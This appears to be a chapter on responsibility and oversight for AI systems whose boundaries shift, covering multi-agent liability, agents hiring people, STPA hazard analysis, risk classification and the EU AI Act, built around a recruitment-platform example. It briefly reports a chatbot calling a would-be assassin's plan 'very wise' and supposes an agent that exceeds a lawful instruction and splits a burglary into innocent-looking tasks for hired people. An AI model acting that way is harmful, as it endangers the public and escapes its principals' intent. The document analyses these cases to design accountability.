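The recruitment platform's suppliers at least stay the same from one day to the next. An AI agent can choose new ones for every task. In a 2026 blog post, Srinivasan, then a law student, considers a coordinating agent from company X that hands work to an agent from company Y, which calls another from company Z. Harm results from the way the three interact, and no person chose that combination. She argues that this strains three liability rules:

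- *Component parts.* Courts can treat the maker of a finished product as the assembler of parts that somebody selected in advance. Here, software selects the parts while the task is under way.
- *Respondeat superior.* An employer answers for what its employees do at work. It is unclear which company, if any, authorised what the last agent in the chain did.
- *Joint wrongdoers.* A court can hold several parties liable for one harm, but to divide the bill it needs evidence of what each contributed, and many systems don't record what passes from one agent to the next.

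California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. When several companies are involved, the wording seems to take this defence away from all of them, although Srinivasan objects that the law doesn't specify which company loses it. The law leaves open how much each company should pay.

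She may also exaggerate the break in authority, since somebody decided to let the software choose the combination of agents. Courts have long dealt with builders who let subcontractors hire others and so don't know who will do the work. The lack of evidence is the more serious problem. Better logs would help, but three experts with complete records of failed multi-agent runs often disagreed about which steps had caused the failure. Courts will still need a rule for cases where the logs don't establish the cause.

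Srinivasan mentions three possible rules. Suppose the loss is $90,000, a court would put the fault at 50% for X, 30% for Y and 20% for Z, and Y is bankrupt:

| Rule | What the victim can recover | Who bears Y's share |
|---|---|---|
| Each company pays in proportion to its fault | $63,000 | The victim |
| Each company is liable for the whole loss | $90,000, from X or Z | X and Z |
| The law presumes that X is mainly responsible | Up to $90,000 from X, unless X proves otherwise | X, or the victim if X succeeds |

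The amounts in the last row depend on how legislators write the presumption. Proportional payment is fairest to the companies, but it works badly when agents can choose suppliers that are short of money. Making each company liable for the full loss protects the victim and gives X a reason to restrict which agents its own agent may call, but it could also ruin Z, which bears only a fifth of the fault. The presumption means the victim doesn't have to prove what happened inside three companies' software, and X is better placed to know what its agent asked the others to do.

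### When an agent hires people

AI agents can also delegate work to people. Krook describes RentAHuman, a website where agents post jobs for humans. In February 2026, one agent advertised for someone to meet its user, David, at the door of a Barcelona club at exactly 19:30 with a cold Pepsi.

The arrangement looks less harmless when an agent splits a job among several people. Suppose it pays one person to photograph the back door of a shop at closing time, another to rent a van and a third to move some boxes at night. Each task is legal by itself, and none of the three knows about the others. Krook argues that criminal law has trouble with such a case because it usually requires a guilty mind as well as an act. The hired people may not know that they are helping with a burglary. The agent isn't a legal person and, in law, can't have a guilty mind, and its user may have asked only for cheap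 stock.

These people enter the system when they accept the job and leave when they are paid. The boundary is dynamic, but anyone with the website's records can locate it fairly precisely. Responsibility is hard to find because knowledge of the plan is split up. A human gang leader could split up a plan the same way, but investigators would then have one person who knew the whole plan.

Krook's three scenarios are hypothetical. In the first, the agent exceeds a lawful instruction. In the second, the user is anonymous and nobody knows what he intended. In the third, a user tells a team of agents to commit a crime and they recruit the humans involved. The paper's nearest real case is that of Jaswant Singh Chail, who planned to kill the Queen. A chatbot told him that the plan was "very wise", and a judge found that its encouragement was part of why he acted. Under English law, a person who said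 such things could probably have been convicted as an accessory.

Krook proposes that users and hired workers should be strictly liable where a risk is common knowledge, and that users who knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards should be guilty of an intent offence. Developers would be liable for harm to the public and for systemic risks. Strict liability is easier to defend for the user, who started the agent and gave it money, than for a worker who carried a box for a small fee. Limiting liability to commonly known risks gives the worker some protection, but the agent can make each task look ordinary. Because the worker will usually be the easiest person to find, a strict rule could make her a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system she had little control over.

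### Duties that follow relationships

Lyreskog and colleagues think the usual ways of assigning responsibility do not work well for these systems. It can be hard to find one person who deserves the blame. Collective responsibility usually requires people to know they belong to a group, to intend the outcome as a group and to contribute to it, but three strangers hired by an agent meet only the last condition.

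They propose a relational account. One party is responsible *to* another for something, and this can look forwards or backwards:

- P has a forward-looking responsibility to Q for X if P owes it to Q to see to it that X happens.
- P has a backward-looking responsibility to Q for X if it is fitting for Q to hold P responsible for X.

On the recruitment platform, the employer might owe each applicant a fair reading of her file. The vendor might owe the employer notice before it changes the ranking, and the recruiters might owe their manager an honest account of what they skip. None of these duties requires an agreed list of the system's parts, which is an advantage when the boundary is fuzzy or keeps moving. The employer's duty to Ines would be the same whether the screener, a recruiter or an undocumented transcription service had caused an unfair reading of her file, and it would remain if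 the employer changed vendors.

But a relationship has to exist before duties can follow from it. Herzberg had no relationship with Uber until its car hit her, and the officials behind Australia's Medicare portal had none of the usual ties with OpenAI. One could reply that road users, who are easy to foresee, already have a relationship with the people who run a system that might harm them, and that seems right. Extending this reply to everybody a system might harm, though, would give companies duties to an unlimited number of people, with no order of priority. Lyreskog and colleagues don't test their way of analysing responsibility on a case, so it is unclear how they would set these priorities.

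They also expect forward-looking duties to matter more than blame, because the aim is to improve the system. That emphasis may be right for an engineer, but improvement often depends on finding out who did what. Thompson criticises the 9/11 Commission for refusing to assign individual blame. He argues that reformers need to separate individual mistakes from faults in an organisation's structure, which requires examining what individuals did. If the employer had only given its recruiters a new duty to read every file, it might never have learned that they had stopped doing so because applications had doubled.

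## Methods for analysing a system without a fixed boundary

Anyone who checked the platform's log of opened files in October would have seen that recruiters were skipping applications, but nobody thought to check it. A method of analysis is useful here if it leads someone to look in the right place before an applicant such as Ines complains. It also has to work when nobody can give a complete list of the system's parts that will stay accurate.

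### Boundary critique

The systems theorist C. West Churchman wanted analysts to "sweep in" more of the world until they saw the whole system. Werner Ulrich built on Churchman's work but gave up this aim. Ulrich and Reynolds (2020) argue in *Critical Systems Heuristics* that every picture of a system, however wide, leaves something out, and that the choice of what to leave out serves some people better than others. Choosing a boundary therefore involves judgements about values as well as facts. An employer that judges its hiring platform only by how fast it fills vacancies has decided, perhaps without noticing, that the treatment of rejected applicants is irrelevant to whether the platform works.

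Boundary critique means bringing such judgements into the open and questioning them. Ulrich, in *A Brief Introduction to Critical Systems Heuristics (CSH)*, offers twelve questions for the purpose, in four groups:

- *Motivation:* whose interests the system serves, what its purpose is, and how anyone would recognise an improvement.
- *Power:* who can change that measure of improvement, what those in charge control, and what lies outside their control.
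- *Knowledge:* who counts as an expert, what counts as expertise, and what people rely on as a guarantee of success.
- *Legitimacy:* who speaks for people who are affected but not involved, what frees those people from the assumptions of the people in charge, and how everyone reconciles different ideas of improvement.

The analyst asks each question twice, once about what is and once about what ought to be. The table shows one question from each group. An applicant might give the "ought" answers shown, and the head of recruitment might give others.

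| Group | Question | "Is" answer in December | "Ought" answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | How does the employer recognise an improvement? | It fills vacancies faster | It also misses fewer strong applicants |
| Power | What lies outside the employer's control? | Who applies, and which model ranks them | Only who applies |
| Knowledge | What do people rely on as a guarantee? | A recruiter approves every rejection | Somebody has read every file |
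| Legitimacy | Who speaks for people who are affected but not involved? | Nobody | Someone outside the recruitment team, such as an employee representative |

Most of what went wrong in the autumn is in the knowledge row. People trusted an approval step that no longer involved any reading.

Ines is affected without being involved. Her application strongly influences the result, which is why the coupling test put applicants inside the system, but she has no say in the platform's purpose or in what counts as success. People with career gaps who have heard that applying is pointless are in the same position, and so are applicants to other companies if the vendor trains its next screener on this employer's decisions. Neither group appears in the employer's records.

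Ulrich also describes a triangle of boundaries, facts and values, in which a change to one should prompt a fresh look at the other two. If the employer widens its boundary to include the low-ranked applicants, the interview rate for people with career gaps becomes a relevant fact. Once somebody has worked out that rate, it is harder to leave fairness out of the measure of success.

An outsider can use the questions too. Ulrich sums up this use as "Don't you claim too much?", and he thinks a challenger needs no special expertise. Ines could ask, "You say that a person approves every rejection. Does that person open the file?" She doesn't need statistics to ask this, and an honest answer would expose the problem. Ulrich also claims that experts lose the advantage of their status once attention turns to their boundary judgements. That seems optimistic, because an employer can ignore Ines's email.

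Boundary critique works well when a boundary is fuzzy, because people can state what the sentiment dashboard does, and for whom it matters, without first agreeing whether it is part of the system. But it has no built-in step for detecting change, so answers from May would have been out of date by December unless somebody had asked again. Ulrich also says that no method can identify the right boundary, and he leaves that decision to democratic institutions. That may suit the cases he and Reynolds discuss, which concern land and natural resources in Botswana and Guyana, but it is harder to apply to recruitment software, which few companies choose democratically.

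He recommends combining the questions with other methods. *Operational Research* (2023), a review of the field that applies analysis to practical decisions, describes a later approach by Gerald Midgley that uses boundary critique to diagnose a problem and other methods to address it. In *Critical Systems Thinking and Design*, Becker reports using Ulrich's questions alongside requirements engineering, the stage at which developers decide what software has to do. Doing this on the platform would have meant asking the questions before June, when the developers gave the assistant its email tool.

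### Hazard analysis

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed a theory of accidents called STAMP. *RL-STPA* (2026) contrasts it with the older view of an accident as a chain of broken components. On Leveson's theory, accidents happen because nothing adequately enforces the limits that keep a system safe, and this can happen when every component works. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the method that goes with the theory. Its main manual is Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), and it has four steps:

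1. Define the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the boundary of the system.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each process and what feedback comes back.
3. List the unsafe control actions, meaning the actions or omissions that could lead to a hazard.
4. Work out scenarios that explain why somebody or something might act in that way.

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft that is about to land. Its legs vibrate as they unfold, and the vibration sets off the touchdown signal. The computer then "believes" that the craft is on the ground, so it switches off the thrusters in mid-air and the craft crashes. Thomas calls such beliefs the controller's process model. The unsafe control action is that the computer disables the thrusters when the spacecraft is in the air. The last condition matters because the same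 command would be correct after landing.

On the recruitment platform, one loss might be that a qualified applicant misses out on a job because nobody considered her. The corresponding hazard is a rejection that is ready to go out although no person has read the application. Turned round, the hazard becomes a constraint, which is that the platform must not send a rejection until a person has read the file. Part of the control structure might look like this, with invented details:

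| Controller | Control action | What it controls | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of recruitment | Sets the rule on reading files | The recruiters | Number of vacancies filled |
| Recruiter | Approves or blocks a rejection | The assistant, which sends the message | The applicant's rank and the draft message |
| Vendor | Replaces the screening model | The ranking | Results on the vendor's own test data |

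The feedback column already looks thin. Nothing in it would let the head of recruitment know whether her team follows the rule.

Now take an unsafe control action that involves a person: *a recruiter approves a rejection when no person has read the file*. (An analyst would also consider what happens if she gives no decision at all, or approves the rejection before a missing certificate arrives.) At least three scenarios could lead to it:

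- *Missing feedback.* The approval screen doesn't show whether anybody has opened the file. She assumes that a colleague has, because the written rule requires it.
- *An outdated belief.* She knows that nobody has opened the file but thinks the top forty contain nearly everyone worth interviewing. For applicants with career gaps, that was roughly true of the old screener but not of the new one, and the vendor hasn't told her that the ranking changed.
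- *Too little time.* At five minutes a file, 100 applications took just over eight hours to read. After applications doubled, the same job takes almost 17 hours, and she still has one working day for it.

Each scenario needs a different remedy: a better approval screen, notice from the vendor, or more staff. Telling the recruiter to be careful fixes none of them. The analysis also gives some protection against Elish's moral crumple zone, because it examines what the operator could see and believe before anyone decides how much to blame her.

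The employer could have written all this down in May, when every recruiter was still reading every file. STPA's main advantage for a changing system is that an analyst can ask what would happen if a safeguard wore away, whereas ordinary testing measures the current arrangement.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies the method to advanced AI to study how people might lose control of a system. One of its constraints requires safeguards and oversight to match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy "at all times". This would cover the assistant in June, when it gained the ability to send email. The constraint is hard to meet because somebody has to find out what the system can do after each change, including unannounced changes by a supplier.

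The method is less helpful when the boundary is fuzzy, because the analyst has to draw one in the first step. *From Silos to Systems: Process-Oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems* (2024) describes an adapted version in which this step needed substantial reinterpretation. Its case studies, one of which involved the care of premature infants, counted poor performance and social harm as losses, as well as injury. The boundaries differed from case to case, partly because developers, users and automated agents had decision-making authority at different points. Such authority is a sensible guide to where to draw the boundary, but on the recruitment platform it is unclear who has it, and the recruiters' account might differ from the log.

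Process models are also harder to identify in software that learns. Engineers can read a lander's code to find out what it treats as touchdown, but a trained network's process model isn't written in its code, so an analyst has to infer it from the network's behaviour.

The work also takes skill and patience. With six controllers, five actions each and four ways for each action to be unsafe, an analyst has 120 possibilities to consider before writing any scenarios. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, says that people need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, offers a more formal procedure for the last step, partly because beginners get stuck there and partly to help reviewers find gaps. STPA is a worst-case method, so the employer learns what could go wrong but not how often it would.

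### Hard choices and three readings of vagueness

Hazard analysis requires some agreement about which losses matter and what words such as "read" mean. Suppose the employer tells applicants that people read their applications. If recruiters open all 200 applications, this is true. It presumably stays true if they skip one, and then one more. It is false once they open none, yet no single skipped application made the difference. Philosophers call this the paradox of the heap, in which someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time.

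Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, think that debates about safe AI are vague in this way. They take three philosophical readings of vagueness and match each with the kind of feedback that its supporters in AI tend to favour:

| Reading | What it says about the heap | Matching feedback | On the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | An exact cut-off exists, but we don't know it | Preference learning, which infers what people want from their choices | Study which files recruiters open and whom they pick |
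| Ontic incomparabilism | No fact about the world supplies a cut-off | Refusal, which means rejecting the system's specification as unsuitable | Let employees or applicants reject automated ranking altogether |
| Semantic indeterminism | The cut-off depends on how a community uses the word | Equitable outcomes, which people check with measures of bias | Agree on a definition of "reviewed", then compare interview rates between groups |

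A strict epistemicist would deny that fuzzy boundaries exist, since on this reading the facts always settle the matter. The other two readings leave room for them. (Dobbe and colleagues use "fuzziness" only for the semantic reading.)

The table shows the risk of relying on one source of feedback. If the employer looked only at the recruiters' behaviour in December, it would conclude that they don't want to read low-ranked files. That conclusion is true but a poor guide to how the employer should treat applicants. Refusal would protect Ines from the screener but wouldn't by itself produce a better way to handle 200 applications. If interview rates were equal, the employer could miss that nobody had read most of the files in either group.

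Readings and feedback match more loosely than the table suggests. Someone can believe that a word has an exact but unknown meaning and still refuse to use a face-recognition system. A person who thinks that no fact settles the cut-off might run a survey to choose one. Dobbe and colleagues describe tendencies in the debate about AI, and a person can fit one of their philosophical labels without being committed to a particular channel.

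Their own proposal is to use all three kinds of feedback and add dissent, so that people can challenge the terms on which everyone else has agreed. The paper's title comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who calls a choice hard when neither option is better, the two aren't equally good, and it matters a great deal which one we pick. The employer may face such a choice between reading every file and answering every applicant within a week, and more data on either option wouldn't necessarily settle it.

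Dobbe and colleagues expect hard choices at four points. When people specify a system, they have to include enough perspectives and still reach a decision. When they choose what the model can represent, they may leave out something important or represent it badly. For example, a screener can't penalise career gaps if it ignores them, but if it records only their length, it can't distinguish illness from idleness. When developers tune the model, they have to check it against both its specification and the conditions of actual use. Once the system is running, the people it affects need a way to leave (exit) and a way to object (voice). Ines can withdraw her application, but that helps her little if other employers use the same screener.

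The framework suits a boundary that changes, provided the channels stay open after deployment. An applicant who asks in October why nobody read her file supplies information that the original designers lacked. Dobbe and colleagues also advise analysts to widen the boundary to include people, organisations and institutions. They give no rule for when to stop, although they recognise the tension between including everybody and reaching a decision. They call the framework conceptual, and it is more a way to organise a discussion than a procedure. Its main burden is maintaining a permanent process for complaints, run by somebody with the power to change the system in response.

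### The switch, the ladder and the matrix

Organisations can't discuss every piece of software they own at length, so they sort systems into classes and focus on the ones that need it. Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2023) reviewed existing classification schemes in *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix* and found three basic models. They judged each model by whether it picks out the right systems, whether ordinary staff can apply it, and whether it stays valid as technology changes.

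The *switch* gives a yes-or-no answer. For example, a definition from the engineering body IEEE covers systems that decide by inference, with or without limited human intervention, and adapt to their context. Anyone can apply such a rule in a few minutes, but it may include or exclude the wrong systems. The recruitment assistant probably qualifies, but the screener has fixed parameters and arguably doesn't adapt, so a strict reader could exempt the component that makes most of the rejections.

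The *ladder* ranks uses by their potential for harm. Germany's Data Ethics Commission proposed five levels, from no special measures for harmless uses to a complete or partial ban for intolerable ones. The EU AI Act also relies on risk classes. Because the ranking depends on harm and not on technology, it remains useful as technology changes, and the screener would be well above the lowest level whether or not it adapts. But somebody has to estimate the harm in advance, and Mökander and colleagues point out that managers under pressure may not want to report a risk that would delay or end a project.

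The *matrix* describes a system along several dimensions. The OECD's version uses the context, the data and input, the model, and the task and output. It can distinguish a screener that advises from one that rejects. It is also laborious, because even three grades on each of four dimensions give 81 combinations, and the OECD divides its dimensions further. Mökander and colleagues consider the matrix the least stable of the classification models, because new technology can make its categories obsolete.

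A switch model is a ladder with two rungs, and a ladder is a matrix with one dimension. An organisation can therefore start with a broad switch and then look more closely only at what passes it.

All three require someone to pick out the thing to classify before classifying it, and when boundaries are unclear, this limitation matters more than the trade-offs between them. If the employer enters its four components one by one, no entry covers the combined effect of the ranking and the reading habit. If it enters the platform as a whole, the entry from May will still describe a process in which people read every file. Even if the levels of a ladder stay the same, a system can move up them without anyone recording the change.

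### Tracking authority, autonomy and accountability

*Toward Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) proposes keeping categories but basing them on quantities that organisations monitor. It compares this to body mass index, a continuous measure for which doctors use cut-offs of 25 and 30 to define "overweight" and "obese". Doctors can use the cut-offs to make decisions, and can revise them without changing how they measure weight and height.

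For AI, they propose three dimensions. Decision authority concerns who really makes the decisions. Process autonomy is how far the system runs without human intervention. Accountability is how people and institutions share out responsibility for the results. The platform might move along them like this:

| | May | June | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision authority: applications that no person opens | 0% | 0% | 80% |
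| Process autonomy: what the assistant sends without approval | Nothing | Interview arrangements | Interview arrangements |
| Accountability: who answers for a rejection | A recruiter who read the file | A recruiter who read the file | A recruiter who clicked "approve" |

The software gained a new power in June and decision authority moved in the autumn, each without a change in the other. A single label such as "human in the loop" would have applied in all three months and hidden both changes.

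Engin and Hand suggest thresholds at which oversight should change. One is when people can no longer check every output and have to rely on samples, which the employer reached when applications doubled. Another is when a system stops informing decisions and starts making them, as the screener did for everyone below fortieth place. A third is when explaining how a system works is no longer enough and overseers have to test its results. The last is when agents begin to behave as a group, as the forty scheduling assistants could if they shared a notes file.

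Deciding exactly where to put a threshold is harder. Suppose the share of applications that nobody opened was 1% in September, 25% in October, 60% in November and 80% in December. A threshold of 10% would have alerted the employer in October. Lowering it to 0.5% would have alerted them in September, over two unopened applications, but probably also in many months when nothing was wrong. Engin and Hand warn against categories that react to noise.

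The choice of what to measure matters even more. One of their suggestions is to track how often clinicians override a diagnostic system, because a falling rate may mean that the system has gained authority. But it may also mean that the system has improved. Take again the reviewer who catches 90% of the errors of a model that errs in 5% of cases. If she overturns nothing else, she overrides 4.5% of its outputs. A year later the rate is 2%, which fits two very different stories:

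| | Model's error rate | Errors she catches | Override rate | Uncorrected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model improved | 2.2% | 90% | 2% | 0.2% of cases |
| She began to defer | 5% | 40% | 2% | 3% of cases |

The second situation leaves more than ten times as many errors as the first. To tell the two apart, an organisation would need planted errors as well as a dashboard of override rates.

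Engin and Hand haven't tested the approach empirically. Their paper is a perspective piece with illustrative examples, and they leave measuring a system's position on each dimension to future work. Their claim that organisations could adjust oversight before harm occurs is therefore still a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by applying the thresholds month by month to old logs from deployments where human review later failed, then counting how many warnings came in time and how many were false. The approach would need to beat a simpler rule, such as reviewing every system twice a year.

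### Choosing a method

The methods differ in what they can do about fuzziness and about change:

| Method | Fuzzy boundary | Changing boundary | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary critique | Good: people can compare boundaries without choosing one first | Poor, unless they repeat the questions | Time with people outside the organisation |
| STPA | Limited: the analyst has to draw a boundary first | Good for changes that the analyst imagines | Trained analysts and long lists |
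| Hard Choices | Good for disputes about meaning and values | Fair, if complaints reach someone who can act | Permanent channels for feedback |
| Switch | Poor: every case is in or out | Poor between reviews | Little time, but more misclassified systems |
| Ladder | Fair: it allows degrees of risk, though of a system already picked out | Poor between reviews | An estimate of harm for each use |
| Matrix | Fair: it records several aspects of a system | Poor between reviews, and its categories date | Much staff time at the start |
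| Dimensional governance | Good in principle: authority can be partial | Designed for it, but Engin and Hand report no test | Continuous data and agreed thresholds |

These ratings are judgements, since no trial has compared the methods on the same deployment. They suggest an order in which an employer with limited time could use the methods. It could first spend an afternoon on Ulrich's questions with an employee representative, which would probably establish that unread rejections matter. A hazard analysis of the approval step alone would then be manageable, and it would identify the missing feedback. After that, the employer could track the share of rejected applicants whose files nobody opened, and repeat the earlier steps whenever that share rose sharply.

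This would have caught the change in the autumn. It would probably have missed the undocumented transcription service behind the video analysis, because nobody at the employer knew there was anything to ask about, control or count. The first sign of the service might have been a candidate's complaint that the software got her words wrong because of her accent, so the employer also needs someone to read complaints that don't fit any category on the form.

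## How the EU AI Act draws the boundary

An employer can analyse its recruitment platform within whatever boundary it finds useful, but its legal duties depend on boundaries that legislators set. In the European Union, most of these come from the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and treats AI largely as a product. A company has to assess a high-risk system before selling or using it. After that, the law needs a test for whether the system in use is still the one the company assessed.

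### What counts as an AI system

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. The system works with some degree of autonomy and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so a screener with fixed parameters can qualify, as can one that keeps learning.

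The Act's wording is close to that of the 2023 definition in the OECD's *What is AI?*. The Act includes autonomy and adaptiveness in the definition itself, while the OECD mentions them in a separate sentence as ways in which AI systems differ. The bigger difference is that the EU attached duties and fines to its definition, while the OECD deliberately left liability out.

Neither definition sets a boundary between one system and the next. The résumé screener and the whole platform are each a machine-based system that infers outputs from inputs. The definition covers most AI agents. Gardhouse and colleagues quote the European Commission, the EU's executive, as saying that an agent contains at least a general-purpose model and usually has an interface, which together make it a system.

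### Purpose and risk class

Article 6 classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment. A system is also high-risk if it has one of the uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment. Either way, the classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider intends, as shown in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. These documents therefore help determine which duties apply.

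The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these rules. They aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The final version should appear by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

Under the draft, a general-purpose system that its provider presents as useful for almost anything is high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertisements show recruiters using the product to rank candidates. Gardhouse and colleagues call it unsettled whether authorities may look past a provider's stated intention, and the draft partly answers this. Authorities may compare the statement with the provider's other materials and with foreseeable uses,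 but the assessment still starts from what the provider wrote.

Under Article 6(3), a system with an Annex III use can be exempt from the high-risk class if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of a finished human activity, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The exemption never covers profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their job performance. A résumé screener that ranks people by suitability therefore remains high-risk.

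A vendor can't make its screener low-risk by adding an "approve" button for a human reviewer. The European Commission says that human involvement can't alter the provider's intended purpose for a system, although it can help to show that the system's task is only preparatory.

### Providers, deployers and how roles change

The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. Providers of high-risk systems have the heavier duties, which include managing risks, checking training data, writing technical documentation and assessing whether the system conforms to the Act. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and tell applicants that the system is helping to decide about them. The employer is a deployer of the screener but the provider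 of the assistant, because it built the assistant itself.

Article 25(1) lists three events that turn a deployer, or anyone else, into a provider:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

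If the employer bought software for sorting customers' emails and used it to rank job applications, the employer would become the provider of a high-risk system without changing any code. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, a 2026 amendment to Article 25(2) requires the original provider to help in such a case by handing over technical documentation, explaining the system's known failures and giving access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for a high-risk use.

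The boundary is harder to draw for chatbots. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user of a tool such as ChatGPT defines its intended purpose, so an employer that uses it for recruitment may become a provider. Article 3(12), however, defines intended purpose by the provider's intention. The two positions can be reconciled if the chatbot company clearly excluded high-risk uses, because the employer then changes the purpose. But a clear exclusion probably also frees the company from its duty to help the employer. The employer would then have a provider's duties for a model it can't inspect, and no right to the documents it needs. If the company hadn't excluded such uses, the chatbot would already be high-risk and the employer would only be its deployer.

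### When a change counts

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider didn't plan for in its first conformity assessment and that is made after the system has gone on the market or into service. The change must also either affect whether the system meets the Act's high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after such a change.

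Under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. Medical-device law has a similar arrangement. Suppose the recruitment vendor's assessment allowed it to retrain the screener every quarter, as long as the top forty still included at least four of the six applicants with career gaps whom recruiters would want to interview. The old screener put five there and the March replacement puts only two, so the exemption doesn't cover the replacement, although it would have if the vendor had set the minimum at two.

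The exception is therefore only as strict as the plan, which the provider writes. For recruitment systems, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment itself. Planning in advance is also difficult because, as the OECD points out, a full assurance about an adaptive system would have to cover every future version under every course its data might take. Automatic tests each time the system adapts, such as the simple limit of four out of six, would make this easier.

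A different test applies to the underlying model. A company that modifies a general-purpose model can itself become a provider of such a model, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines use the amount of computation as the main indicator. The company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. If the company can't determine or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for the most capable models, which are classified under the Act as carrying systemic risk.

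An employer that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand interview notes will be far below either number. It remains the provider of the assistant, which is a system, but does not become the provider of the model inside it. The threshold is easy to apply, but it measures the amount of extra training rather than how the training changes the model's behaviour. Changing how a model treats applicants can take much less training than teaching it Finnish.

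### What the oversight duty covers

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of her tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. The deployer must choose overseers with enough competence, training and authority.

These rules mostly concern what an overseer is able to do. In December the recruiters could still have opened any file, so the screener's design may have complied with Article 14 even though nobody opened most of them. The employer broke its own duties if the vendor's instructions require a person to read each application before rejecting it, but not if they only require a recruiter to approve each rejection. Experiments on people who work with AI recommendations give little reason to think that approval alone will catch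 many mistakes.

### The platform as four systems

If each component counts as a separate system, the draft guidelines support the appliedAI Institute in classing the screener and the video analysis as high-risk, since the guidelines' examples include tools that rank applicants and tools that score recorded answers. If the video analysis inferred emotions from candidates' faces or voices, it could fall under the Act's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace, and then compliance work would not make it lawful. The sentiment dashboard doesn't have this problem if candidates give feedback in writing, because the European Commission doesn't count typed text as biometric data.

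The assistant's class depends on what it does. If it only tidies a recruiter's finished notes, it probably just improves the result of a human activity. If it adds the screener's ranking and recommends whom to hire, it evaluates candidates and is high-risk. Its work from June onwards is easier to classify because the draft gives interview scheduling as an example of a narrow procedural task. To use the exemption, the employer, as provider, has to write down why the assistant qualifies and register it in an EU database before putting it into service.

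The email tool also creates a duty to disclose that doesn't depend on the risk class. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* explains that since 2 August 2026, providers of systems that interact directly with people have had to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Internal assistants for trained staff are an exception. In May the assistant wrote only for recruiters, so the exception could apply. In June it began writing to applicants, so the employer had to tell them they were dealing with AI.

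### The platform as one system

In the draft guidelines, the European Commission also treats several AI systems as one when they form a larger system whose joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. It says this stops companies from avoiding the high-risk class by splitting a product into harmless-looking pieces. The rule also covers AI agents that act together for a high-risk purpose. A component falls outside the combined system only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't contribute to that purpose. A lawyer quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons called the rule particularly helpful for agentic systems.

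On the recruitment platform, the screener and the video analysis jointly influence who gets a job. The assistant puts their results into the notes that recruiters read, so it probably belongs to the combined system. If so, its procedural tasks can't exempt it. The dashboard probably stays outside because it feeds no output into any individual case, though it slightly influences the interviews. The rule thus sets a threshold for the fuzzy case, but people can still disagree about what "materially" means.

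| | Four systems | One system |
|---|---|---|
| Screener | High-risk, with the platform vendor as provider | Part of a high-risk system |
| Video analysis | High-risk, with the third party as provider | Part of a high-risk system |
| Assistant | Transparency duties, with the employer as provider | Part of a high-risk system |
| Dashboard | Low risk, with few or no duties | Probably outside |
| Who assesses the combination | Nobody has a clear duty to | The provider of the whole |
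| Does Article 14 cover the screen for approving rejections? | No, because the screen belongs to the assistant | Yes |

The last row matters most to Ines because her rejection passed through an approval screen that didn't show whether anybody had opened her file. If the platform is four systems, the vendor and the video company have to make the screener and the video analysis open to oversight, but the screen where oversight failed is part of a system that duty doesn't cover. If the platform is one system, somebody has to design that screen so that a recruiter can oversee the decision.

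It is less clear who the provider is. The platform vendor sells the platform under its own name and gives customers access to the video analysis, so it is the natural provider of everything it supplies. But the platform is combined with the assistant only at the employer's offices. If connecting the assistant was a substantial modification, the employer became the provider of the whole system and now has to document a screener that it can't inspect. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, so for now the draft is clearer about the platform's risk class than about who is responsible for the platform.

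### What a badly drawn line costs

If a company draws the line too broadly, it applies high-risk rules to components that don't need them. According to the appliedAI Institute, it may also take on a provider's duties for tools it merely uses. Suppose each of the four components gets a new version every month. If only the screener and the video analysis are high-risk, somebody has to check 24 changes a year for substantial modifications. If the employer treats everything, including the dashboard, as one high-risk system, it has to check 48 changes and how each affects the other parts. A small employer might reasonably respond by refusing updates, including those that fix mistakes.

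Drawing the boundary too narrowly saves money until something goes wrong. If the components are treated as separate systems, each company could fully document its own component without anyone documenting the combination, even though the combination kept people with career gaps from getting interviews. A narrow boundary is also legally risky, because authorities can order a provider to reclassify a system and can fine it for misclassifying the system to avoid the rules.

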